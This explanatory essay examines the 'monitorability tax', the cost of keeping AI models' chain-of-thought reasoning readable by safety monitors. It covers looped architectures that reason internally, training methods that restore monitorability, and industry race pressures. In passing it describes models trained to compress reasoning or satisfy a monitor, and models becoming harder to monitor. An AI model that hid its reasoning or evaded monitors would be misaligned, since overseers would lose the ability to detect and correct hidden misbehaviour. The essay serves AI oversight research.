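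Nobody designed reasoning models to be overseen by reading their reasoning. They write it in human language because they first learned from human writing, and because they can't do long reasoning between one token and the next. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the ability to monitor this reasoning a unique opportunity for safety, but warned that it might be fragile. They asked developers to consider how each design decision would affect it.

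The *monitorability tax* is the extra cost or lost performance that comes from keeping a model's reasoning open to this kind of inspection. The legibility tax in the maths experiment was similar, but it concerned finished solutions that people could check. Here the model can give any answer, as long as someone can see how it got there.

According to the Russian business publication Инк, OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a fairly small model with a long chain of reasoning can sometimes match a more powerful model that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor because it writes out more of its thinking, but it needs more computation, which is the tax in this case.

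Suppose, with invented figures, that a large model uses 100 units of computation per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, for a total of 100,000 units. A small model uses 10 units per token but needs 13,000 tokens, or 130,000 units, so the monitorability tax is 30 per cent. Measured by output per unit of computation, the small model is 77 per cent as efficient as the large one, below the 90 per cent standard attributed to Christiano. It would have to finish in about 11,100 tokens to meet that standard. The customer would also wait more than three times as long for an answer, even if the small model wrote each token four times as fast.

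This tax recurs with every answer, so it is the kind Christiano's falling-share standard was meant to catch. A company could reduce it by using the small model only for jobs in which hidden misbehaviour would do serious damage. If those jobs accounted for a tenth of its computation, the average tax would be 3 per cent. But on some tasks the small model won't match the large one, no matter how much computation it spends on reasoning.

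Training may be a cheaper way to keep models monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a model to keep information about its eventual output in its written reasoning, without specifying in advance what a monitor will look for. The method restored much of the lost monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, for example by training them to compress their reasoning or to satisfy a monitor. It also improved unaltered models on three tests. If the reasoning doesn't have to become much longer, most of the cost is a single stage of training, which could shrink as a share of the total cost as models grow.

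OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, mentioned both kinds of remedy when the company released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes him on getting models to be "more verbose in their chain of thought" and on monitoring their *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally. A longer chain of thought takes more compute every time the model is used. Monitoring activations might take much less, but people would have to learn what the numbers mean.

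### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Competition also pushes developers towards models that write less. Astra uses a partly *looped* design, in which a token passes several times through the same block of the network before the model writes anything. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. A developer who gave up such savings to keep reasoning readable would need two to ten times as much computing power as a rival.

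The savings in a frontier model may be much smaller. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from the same week, quotes an estimate that running a block twice makes a model perform like one 1.38 times its size. By that estimate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would match an ordinary one with 10 trillion. Kahn describes a second commercial attraction. Rivals can train their own models on a company's written reasoning, but reasoning that stays inside the network is harder to copy.

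A looped model can still write out its thoughts. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that ordinary layers also compute things nobody can read, and that a larger model would have the same effect as looping. How legible the reasoning is depends on how much a model can work out before it has to write something down. Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible.

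A factor of two may still be significant. The forum post cites research in which adding about 30 per cent more layers doubled the length of the tasks a model could do without writing anything. If that relationship held, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The post's author, who worked on that research, had little confidence in the exact figure and expected extra loops to help less than extra layers.

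Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in the post, worried that a company might increase the number of loops when a competitor got ahead. It is unclear whether that would be worthwhile. An earlier looped model was trained with an average of 32 loops, but the largest one published by July 2026 used only two, which suggests that a few loops may currently be most efficient. The author took this history from an AI model's summary and hadn't read most of the papers.

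Monitorability may decline even if nobody chooses to reduce it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models that had become better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning. Training by reward or on text from other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. The researchers called both abilities imperfect signs of monitorability but concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In some tests, however, the models with more control were no better at avoiding a monitor.

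OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the trend continues, the monitorability tax will probably rise, whereas the falling-share standard requires it to fall. The best models would solve harder problems with little or no writing, and a smaller model that still has to write everything down would need more and more tokens to match them, until it couldn't match them at all.

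The race argument applies here almost unchanged. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard with careful technical specifications. A limit on depth is an obvious candidate for that standard, since Pachocki had already described Astra in terms of depth. But Irving, who had consulted specialists in the mathematics of circuits, warned that such a limit guarantees very little unless it is set very low, and a very low limit would sacrifice the most performance.
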